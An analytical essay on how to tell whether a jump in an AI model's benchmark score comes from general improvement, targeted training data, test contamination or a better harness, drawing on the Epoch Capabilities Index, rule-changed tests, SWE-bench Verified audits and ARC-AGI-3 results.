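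The second student didn't become more broadly talented from those 100 hours. Sutskever says such people have "it" before they start. His comparison is therefore mostly about how to interpret a score. A high score after little practice suggests broad ability, whereas one after enormous practice could come from the practice alone. He offers no measurements, and he overstates the contrast with pretraining, where developers also select data, as OpenAI did with its chess games.

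Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the strongest reply to this view in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. He was answering a similar objection, which Patel attributed to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Amodei said that pretraining had once looked just as narrow. GPT-1 learned from a small body of literary text, and improving on that text didn't help it much with other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers extend it from maths competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

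Patel asked why, in that case, companies are building practice tasks to teach models particular programs such as Slack. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, replied that the aim is to collect enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. This is a reasonable prediction, but the history of GPT-2 can't confirm it. A proper test would keep the amount of reinforcement learning fixed, spread it over more and more domains, and measure performance on domains left out of the training. In the game experiment, training on three games instead of one raised the smallest model's score by only another 1.1 points, but three simple games are far too few to settle the question.

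Despite their differences, Amodei and Sutskever agree that people learn from far less data than models do. Amodei accepts that models need trillions of tokens, and he calls the gap a genuine puzzle. Sutskever thinks evolution might explain it for vision and movement, but not for maths and programming, which are too recent. He concludes that people must have a better way of learning.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most such comparisons are unfair because an adult brings years of experience to a new task, unlike an untrained network. People took under two minutes to finish a simple video game, but over 20 minutes when experimenters disguised its objects so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a wall. The student in Sutskever's example also brings experience, having spent many years learning language and solving everyday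 problems before starting to program.

In the comments, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the gap remains even with equal experience. He says no existing general method could train for the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. An older experiment by Nam and McClelland partly supports Byrnes. Adults learned an abstract reasoning task from a short tutorial and some feedback, and their ability to generalize beyond the examples differed drastically from that of a typical neural network of the time. That network was much weaker than today's models, which can often pick up a new notation from a single example in the prompt.

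The dispute affects how to interpret progress on many tasks at once. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, with little progress in how much a model learns from each example. If he is right, a developer could raise scores on 100 tasks by adding practice for each one, and the result would look like general improvement even if training on one task had not helped with any other.

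A model that improves only at chess after training on chess games is not so different from people, who also show little improvement in unrelated skills after learning chess. Sala and Gobet's *Beyond the 64 Squares* combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools, with 5,221 participants in total. Blanch (2022) reports that the average benefit for academic and cognitive skills was 0.34 standard deviations, enough to put the average child who took lessons ahead of about 63% of those who didn't. Blanch calls this effect rather weak and criticises the design of the studies. In *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that chess lessons had an effect. Their single trial included more than 4,000 children in England and used random assignment to separate the effect of the lessons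 from other differences between the children. Chess players do tend to outperform other people on tests of cognitive skills, according to a meta-analysis cited by The Learning Scientists (2017) in *Do Lessons in Music, Chess, or "Brain Training" Cause Students to do Better in School?*, but perhaps because people with those skills are more likely to take up the game.

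## Do scores on different tests rise together?

Scores on different tests mostly rise together. A single number for each model predicts most of its benchmark scores fairly well, so an outsider can estimate how much of a jump general improvement would explain. This evidence comes from comparing many released models, whereas the experiments on transfer changed one model at a time. The comparison can't show what happens inside any of the models, and the scores could rise together for more than one reason.

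Epoch AI measured how similarly models rank on different benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between two of them was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. According to the summary, the median was only a little higher for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for benchmarks of different types (0.68), but the notes on the analysis swap these two figures. Some of the correlation arises because models have improved over time. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks with results spanning many years correlate strongly whatever they measure.

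### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general factor calculated from dozens of benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which resembles the methods that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

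where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is the test's steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings, with the test taking the place of the opponent.

A program starts with every C and D at zero and adjusts them, along with the steepness of each test, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. The method works despite the missing scores because the tests have models in common. If one model took tests A and B and another took tests B and C, their results on B make it possible to compare them.

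The prediction depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Tests differ in steepness, so the same general improvement can produce very different gains. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's steepness is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its predicted score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The larger gain on ARC-AGI wouldn't be a capability spike in this example, because the same general improvement produces both gains.

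Ho and colleagues found that the formula fits well where there is enough data. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The program had used those same scores to estimate C and D, so a better check is whether C, the model's capability, predicts something else. The researchers compared C with each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But both measures rise with release date, which makes a close match easier to get.

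GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI. Progress then sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 173.4 and Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* by the blogger thezvi.

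Differences of a point or two on the index mean little. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. New results also change the estimates for old models, and its estimate was 161.0 in an earlier edition. The index also doesn't separate the causes of general improvement. If thinking for longer raises a model's scores on many tests, C rises just as it would after better training.

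### How much of a jump does general improvement explain?

Suppose a test has a steepness of 0.3 and a difficulty of 152, and a new release raises a model's capability from 150 to 155. The predicted score rises from 1 / (1 + exp(0.6)), or 35%, to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71%. If the old model scored 35% and the new one scores 90%, general improvement explains 36 of the 55 points. Only the remaining 19 points, the residual, need a special explanation, such as targeted data or contamination.

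A spike requires the residual to grow between releases, so the old model's residual matters too. If the old model had scored 54%, it would already have been 19 points above its predicted score, and the new model would only have kept an existing strength, which would be jaggedness rather than a spike.

A residual of 19 points could also be chance. Epoch AI estimates a separate amount of noise for each benchmark, with a standard deviation of

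2s√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted score and s is the noise at a predicted score of 50%. If s is 10 points, the standard deviation at 71% is about 9 points, so the residual in the example is about twice the usual scatter. That is suggestive for one test chosen in advance. But among more than 1,000 scores, a few dozen residuals of that size would occur by chance, and people tend to notice the largest ones.

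Residuals in percentage points are also hard to compare between tests. A model with a predicted score of 95% can't beat that prediction by more than five points, however much targeted practice it had. One solution is to convert the observed score into the capability it would normally require. In the example, a score of 90% would require a capability of about 159.3, roughly four points above the model's 155.

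Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* applies this idea to whole fields. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well on maths tests as a typical model with a general index of 160. The indexes can show a one-off jump, or a developer's models going from below average in a field to above average, but not whether maths has improved faster than other fields, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

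The test on which the score jumped may be one of the tests used to calculate C. If so, the high score raises C, which raises the predicted score and makes the residual smaller. This matters most for a new model with few results, since the index requires only four. Estimating C from the other tests avoids the problem.

The general factor supports the suspicion that something specific to chess, or to the test, caused the erratic chess ratings of OpenAI's recent models. The index in Epoch AI's table rose steadily, from 156.5 for GPT-5.4 to 158.7 for GPT-5.5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the models' chess ratings fell sharply and then more than recovered.

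Claude Fable 5.2 may be a more recent example of a large residual. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, while Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The score on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, rose less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. The size of the RoboDojo residual depends on that test's steepness. If RoboDojo were as steep as ARC-AGI, the jump would require about 7.5 points of general capability, roughly what the best models gain in half a year.

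Anthropic says Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, the cause could be transfer, and a large residual would not be a sign of targeted robot data. Better vision is one possible cause, since RoboDojo requires a model to work from camera images. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the score on Chartography, a test of reading charts, rose from 44.8% to 73.4% between the same two models. An improvement in vision would be broader than one test but narrower than general capability.

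### Is one factor enough?

A second factor, which separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's, may explain some of what the general factor misses. The formula behind the index assumes that one number is enough to describe each model. Researchers can test this assumption with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the tests had nothing in common, no sum would capture much more variation than the others.

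Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto built a combined measure in 2024, before the index. The index uses only the scores, and Ho and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that assumed a relationship between performance and either training computation or task length.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance in benchmark scores. Every benchmark listed has a positive weight on this component, and the weights are fairly similar, from 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. A model that scores high on the component therefore tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

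The second component is much smaller, though Epoch charts its size without giving a percentage. Epoch compared the components with those found in random data and described the second as borderline significant. The rest were no larger than noise would produce. A model's score on the second component rises with its results on tests that require acting over many steps, such as operating a computer, and falls with its results on vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch called the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

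Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' scores with those predicted from the index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the developers optimised for different things.

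The first component may explain only half of the variance partly because Epoch AI included only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. That narrows the range between the weakest and strongest models, so there is less general variation to explain. However, the analysts estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar cases, which probably made the data look more orderly than a complete table would.

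The analysis also can't rule out narrow skills, because a component stands out when several tests vary together. If a developer improved a skill that only one benchmark measures, most of the gain would look like noise, even if it were large and real. The analysis could easily miss a jump in chess, for example.

### Why do the scores rise together?

A general factor can appear even if models have no general ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Newer models would then improve in every field at once, much as Patel describes, even if practice in one field never helped in another.

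Epoch says benchmark scores would look about the same whether models have a general ability that carries over between fields or developers train them for each field separately. It sees slight evidence for separate training in Anthropic's models, which didn't become exceptional at advanced maths when the company concentrated on programming. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. But that spending doesn't settle the question either, since developers might buy data for one field and find that it helps in many others.

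The best evidence that scores don't rise together only because developers add data for each test comes from experiments that control the data, such as Du and colleagues' comparison of models trained on the same text. Nobody added data for particular tests between one model and the next, so scores on most tests must have risen together for another reason. However, those models were only pretrained, and developers now add many kinds of specialised training afterwards. Both explanations could be partly right, since pretraining could improve scores broadly and later training could raise them further in individual fields.

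Another objection is that the choice of benchmarks affects what counts as general. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. Each benchmark also counts equally, so splitting one test into two similar halves would double its influence. Developers train for many of the skills that popular benchmarks measure. Epoch AI accepts that some developers optimise for the benchmarks themselves, which can make a model's index too high. It says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more.

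Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing more varied tests or weighting some tests more heavily, but they can only include abilities that someone has measured. A model could improve on every test in the index and remain poor at a task that no benchmark covers. Conversely, KinGPT, the small model trained on chess puzzles, would have almost no general capability by this measure, despite its high puzzle score.

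Correlation across models also doesn't show that a single faculty inside each model produces its scores on different tests. If richer schools taught every subject better, pupils' marks in maths and French would rise together because of the school, even if learning one subject didn't help with the other. For language models, the common cause could be the amount of computation, the quality of the data or the size of the developer's budget.

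Test scores that rise together across many models don't always rise together when someone trains a single model further. Huan and colleagues trained a model to copy maths solutions, which made it better at maths but worse on most other tests. A general factor therefore can't predict how extra chess training will affect a model's other abilities.

This objection matters less for measuring a spike, because the formula only has to predict what a model with a given record would normally score on a test, whatever the reason. But the objection does mean that a small residual can't rule out targeted training data. If a developer added such data in every field, all the scores could rise as predicted, and the residuals wouldn't reveal it.

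The scale is also open to dispute. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index. The forum post *General capability* argues that comparing rates of progress requires a scale that is linear in capability, and that existing measures may only put models in roughly the right order. This is a serious problem for claims that progress is speeding up, but less of one for residuals, because stretching part of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would leave every predicted score the same.

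### A game outside the benchmarks

Epoch's analysts suggest testing the general factor on something unusual that models haven't trained for, but people outside the developers don't know what models have trained for. Epoch has since built a benchmark around Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI says developers have probably not made such games a priority, although focused training could plausibly help.

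The benchmark measures how well a model plays at first and whether it learns from repeated play. A model plays the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times, with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. It can take notes, and its goal is to score as high as possible in the last fifth of its games. The maximum score is 21 objectives, and one experienced human player reached about 20. Epoch guesses that new players would score 0 to 8 on their first attempt.

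Newer models scored modestly higher than older ones. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5, with a general index about 9 points higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.1, with one about 13 points higher. So some of the general improvement seems to have carried over to a task that developers probably didn't target. The estimates are noisy, though, and Epoch says GPT-5.2 may be about as good as GPT-5.5. There are also too few models to tell whether the gains match what the index would predict.

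The improvement came from better first games. Scores stayed roughly level over 30 games, and newer models showed no sign of learning more from experience than older ones. The models repeatedly made the tactical mistake of taking too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert.

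The models also explored too little. Before each game, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch counted 32 basic types of deck, but the models kept returning to a few of them. The older Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended games 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch also gave the models an experienced player's advice, which raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives compared with the basic setup of ten games. Epoch later replaced this advice with more specific step-by-step instructions and reported a larger effect. Part of the models' problem was therefore finding a good strategy for themselves. A different harness might help them find one, although Epoch's informal trials with code execution and programming tools brought no significant gain.

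Epoch interprets the results as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they trained on. That is a reasonable explanation for their poor play, but they may have failed to learn because they took poor notes or tried too few strategies, which could happen even in a familiar game. Running the same test on a game that developers are known to have trained for would help separate the two explanations. The models tested also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

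## How can an outsider tell why a score jumped?

An outsider can test explanations for a jump by changing one feature of the test and measuring how much of the jump remains. The checks below don't require access to the training data, but each can distinguish between only some of the possible causes. The table shows the results to expect for each cause if it explained the whole jump.

| Check | General improvement | Targeted data | Contamination | Better elicitation |
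|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump shrinks | Jump remains |
| Questions newer than the training data | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump shrinks | Jump remains |
| Same task with changed rules | Jump mostly remains | Jump shrinks | Jump shrinks | Jump mostly remains |
| Related tasks that nobody targeted | They rise too | They stay roughly flat | They stay flat | They may rise |
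| Old and new model in the same harness | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump remains | Jump shrinks |

Testing a model on new questions can reveal memorised answers, but it can't show whether the score jumped because of general improvement or training data aimed at the task. Changing the task's rules or testing the model on related tasks is better for that, though the results are harder to interpret.

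### New questions for an old test

GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, had been public since 2021, and by 2024 many people suspected that models had memorised parts of it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without using language models.

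The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the researchers checked this. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Other people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

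Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Memorised questions had inflated some scores, but not nearly enough to explain a jump from, say, 40% to 80%.

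Contamination probably wasn't the only cause of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models tend to assign higher probability to text in their training data. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned it a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained on data that resembled the benchmark, or chosen the model version that scored best on it.

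A model trained on thousands of varied imitations of GSM8K problems could do well on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so a small drop between the two doesn't rule out heavy targeted training. A new version of a test also becomes less useful once it is public, and testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, who could then train on them. Zhang and colleagues accepted this risk because they believed that developers don't usually train on such data.

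*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, uses a similar comparison between cases that an AI agent can work on and hidden ones, and corrects for the possibility that the hidden cases are harder. In a task about designing buildings, the researchers ran the best-known designs on both sets to measure how much their scores fell on the hidden cases. Scores for six models' designs fell by 0.107 more than that on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so even the corrected gap overstates how closely the agents had fitted their designs to the visible cases.

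### Questions newer than the training data

Testers can also use questions that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so testers can keep only those published after a model's training cutoff. The 2025 AIME served a similar purpose in the experiment that trained models on games.

Testing a model on questions published after its training cutoff rules out copying the exact answer if the cutoff is correct. But outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff, which may not cover all the data added in post-training. New questions can also closely resemble old ones. Competition problems reuse standard methods, and a developer can train a model on years of earlier problems without seeing any of the new ones.

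Questions published after a model's training cutoff may also differ in difficulty from those it could have seen, so a lower score on them doesn't prove contamination. Testing an older model whose cutoff precedes both groups of questions helps show whether the newer ones are harder. Chance alone can also produce a sizeable gap when the sample is small. On 30 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

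### Changed rules

A model that has learned a general skill should still be able to apply it when the rules change. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 11 tasks. In the chess task, the model had to say whether all the moves in a four-move opening were legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%.

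GPT-4 answered correctly 87.8% of the time under the normal setup and 53.6% after the knights and bishops were swapped, even when prompted to think step by step. It could always name the pieces' new starting squares, so it had processed the change, but it couldn't reliably work out which moves followed from the new position.

Their table also compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the same two generations as in Karpathy's chess example, on four of the tasks with step-by-step prompts.

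| Task and change | GPT-3.5, normal | GPT-4, normal | GPT-3.5, changed | GPT-4, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chess openings; knights and bishops swapped | 60.2% | 87.8% | 48.9% | 53.6% |
| Two-digit addition; base 9 instead of base 10 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 9.8% | 38.6% |
| The card game SET; one rule reversed | 37.0% | 100.0% | 7.0% | 61.0% |
| Logical deduction; premises that contradict common sense | 65.4% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 82.7% |

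GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the changed versions of addition, SET and logic, so it had improved at more than the familiar forms of these tasks. In chess, it gained almost 28 points under the normal setup but scored close to guessing after the swap. We would expect this if added chess games explained most of the improvement. The result supports Karpathy's explanation better than the normal chess score alone does, although it concerns the legality of openings, not playing strength.

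A model may also score low under changed rules because the new version is harder, or because the model needs some practice before it can use what it knows. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues didn't try adding examples for chess. In the randomly assembled positions of Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 made fewer illegal moves when it had time to reason, though it still made some. A newer model might therefore also do better with swapped pieces.

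A high score on the changed version isn't conclusive either, because that version may also have been in the training data. The swapped chess setup is already one of the starting positions in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row. GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Testers' best option is to invent a change and keep it private, but a developer could still have trained the model on many other variants.

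### Related tasks that nobody targeted

A more direct way to tell targeted data from general improvement is to check scores on tasks that need similar skills but that developers had little reason to train for. For a jump in chess, these might be obscure board games or planning puzzles on a grid. The tester should choose the tasks before seeing the results, because among dozens of tasks, some scores will stay flat by chance. Testers can use residuals to apply the same idea to many tests at once, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a comparison between benchmarks to look for inflated scores after a test's release.

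If the related tasks also improve, targeted data could still be the cause, because training can transfer to other tasks, as it did when Huan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to maths problems. If the related tasks stay flat, they may have been too easy or too hard to show a general improvement, or the prompt may not have suited them. Someone who can train the models can also give both models the same practice before the test, but outsiders can rarely do this with the leading commercial models.

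Bayes' rule shows how much a flat result should change someone's mind. Suppose a chess score jumps and we start by considering targeted data and general improvement equally likely. We then find that related tasks stayed flat. Using invented numbers, suppose this result has a probability of 0.6 if the cause was targeted data and 0.1 if it was general improvement. Then

P(targeted data | flat) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

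The probability that targeted data caused the jump is now about 86%, because the flat result was six times as probable under that explanation as under a gain in general ability. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Probability of targeted data |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Targeted data starts at 20% instead of 50% | 60% |
| Flat result has probability 0.3 under general improvement | 67% |
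| Better elicitation is a third, equally likely cause, with probability 0.5 of a flat result | 50% |

The assumption that there are only two possible causes matters most in this example. A new prompt format might help with chess and nothing else, and leaving out this possibility makes the other explanations look more probable than they are. The 86% also assumes that only one cause was at work, so it doesn't mean that data produced 86% of the jump.

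The probability of 0.6 is also hard to estimate. In the maths experiment, most scores outside maths fell after the model was trained to copy solutions but rose after reinforcement learning on the same problems. A realistic estimate would therefore depend on the training method, which outsiders often don't know.

Rising scores on related tasks would be weaker evidence. With the original numbers, the probability of seeing them is 0.4 if the cause was targeted data and 0.9 if it was general improvement, so a rise would lower the probability of targeted data from 50% to 31%. Flat results on two related tasks would raise that probability from 50% to 97% if the results were independent. But if both tasks used the same unsuitable prompt, the second result would add almost no evidence.

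### Several harnesses, and what developers disclose

Since a model's training doesn't change between harnesses, running it in several shows how much its score depends on the setup. To explain a jump between two releases, a tester needs results for both models in each harness, because a new harness might have helped the old model just as much.

Another harness may raise a model's score by doing part of the task rather than by bringing out the model's own ability. Tang's chess engine, for example, listed the legal moves. Developers also tune their models to work with particular software, so testing every model in the same harness can put some models at a disadvantage.

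Developers can also say what they trained on, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's chess games. Most products have no such statement, and the lack of one isn't evidence that the developer avoided targeted data. A disclosure deserves more weight when it counts against the developer's own results, or when someone else can repeat the experiment behind it.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after three experts checked each of 1,699 problems from the original benchmark.

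In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why models failed the remaining problems, the company examined 138 that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the problem description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a solution that used any other name failed.

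The company also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details of the software release that had introduced that setting.

OpenAI then checked three models for memorised solutions: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official solution and 15 turns to draw out anything the tested model had memorised. All three reproduced material from at least some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after being given a short piece of the description, and Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced details of a problem and its solution when given little more than the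 problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. OpenAI published examples without saying what share of the problems each model could recite, and a model that remembers a solution might also have been able to work it out. The faulty tests increase the effect of exposure, because a model that has seen the official solution can supply a required name that even an excellent programmer couldn't guess.

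A rough calculation shows why small gains near the top had become hard to interpret. The flaws affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had not seen the answers and could solve none of these problems would score at most about 84%, only three points above the record. The six-point rise corresponds to 30 problems, about as many as the almost impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved. But earlier models may have solved some of those too, so exposure to the answers may not explain the whole rise. Exposure explains even less of the much larger gains made when the benchmark was new.

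Changes to the test software also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its own test software in February 2026. A jump in Epoch's results around that date could come partly from the upgrade.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete solution. In eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI has since audited this benchmark for flaws too. Memorised answers seem unlikely to explain most of the 57-point rise, because the contamination check found so little. Targeted training data could explain much more of it, because the tasks come from the recorded history of software projects, and a developer could create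 similar practice tasks from thousands of other projects.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

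The difference came from the harness, especially its handling of the model's memory. In the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for preserving its models' hidden reasoning between requests and summarising long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, so the different reasoning settings behind the two headline scores don't explain the gap.

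More surprisingly, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score. If that setting really turns reasoning off, there was little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps the way the harness manages long conversations. ARC Prize doesn't explain which feature helped at that setting.

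OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages. The official harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from arguing that the official harness underrated its model, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support that argument.

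TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points higher. Astra gained the other 37 points only when run with the Provider Adapter. Testing Sol with the Provider Adapter on the same games would show whether Astra's lead is larger or smaller there.

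The 55 points are still unexplained. Astra can't have simply copied solutions from the public games, because the reported scores come from ARC Prize's Semi-Private set. But OpenAI could have trained it on the 25 public games and many similar ones. In 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had similarly trained the version of o3 tested on the first ARC-AGI benchmark on most of that benchmark's public training tasks, which exist for that purpose. ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't cover the model's training data.

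Some of Astra's behaviour suggests it was working out the rules as it played. It wrote compact notes about objects, rules and plans, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That counts against simple recall, but practice on other puzzle games could also teach a model how to explore a new one. ARC Prize regards the result as progress towards generalisation but acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and a narrow format. Testing Astra on games in a very different format, such as Earthborne Rangers, would help show how far the skill extends.

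ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard harness score is better for comparing models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's software.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of which were unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, selected the conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult.

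On the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Two successes are too few to rule out luck. If Astra and Sol were equally good and exactly two problems were solved by only one of them, Astra would have solved both a quarter of the time. Astra's repeated attempts make luck less likely, because it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. The other models each tried both problems once and failed.

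A model can't copy an answer that nobody has found, so these results on the Erdős problems rule out the usual kind of contamination. OpenAI funded the original four tiers of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which describes a separate benchmark of unsolved problems. But there was no answer key to the Erdős problems for any developer to obtain.

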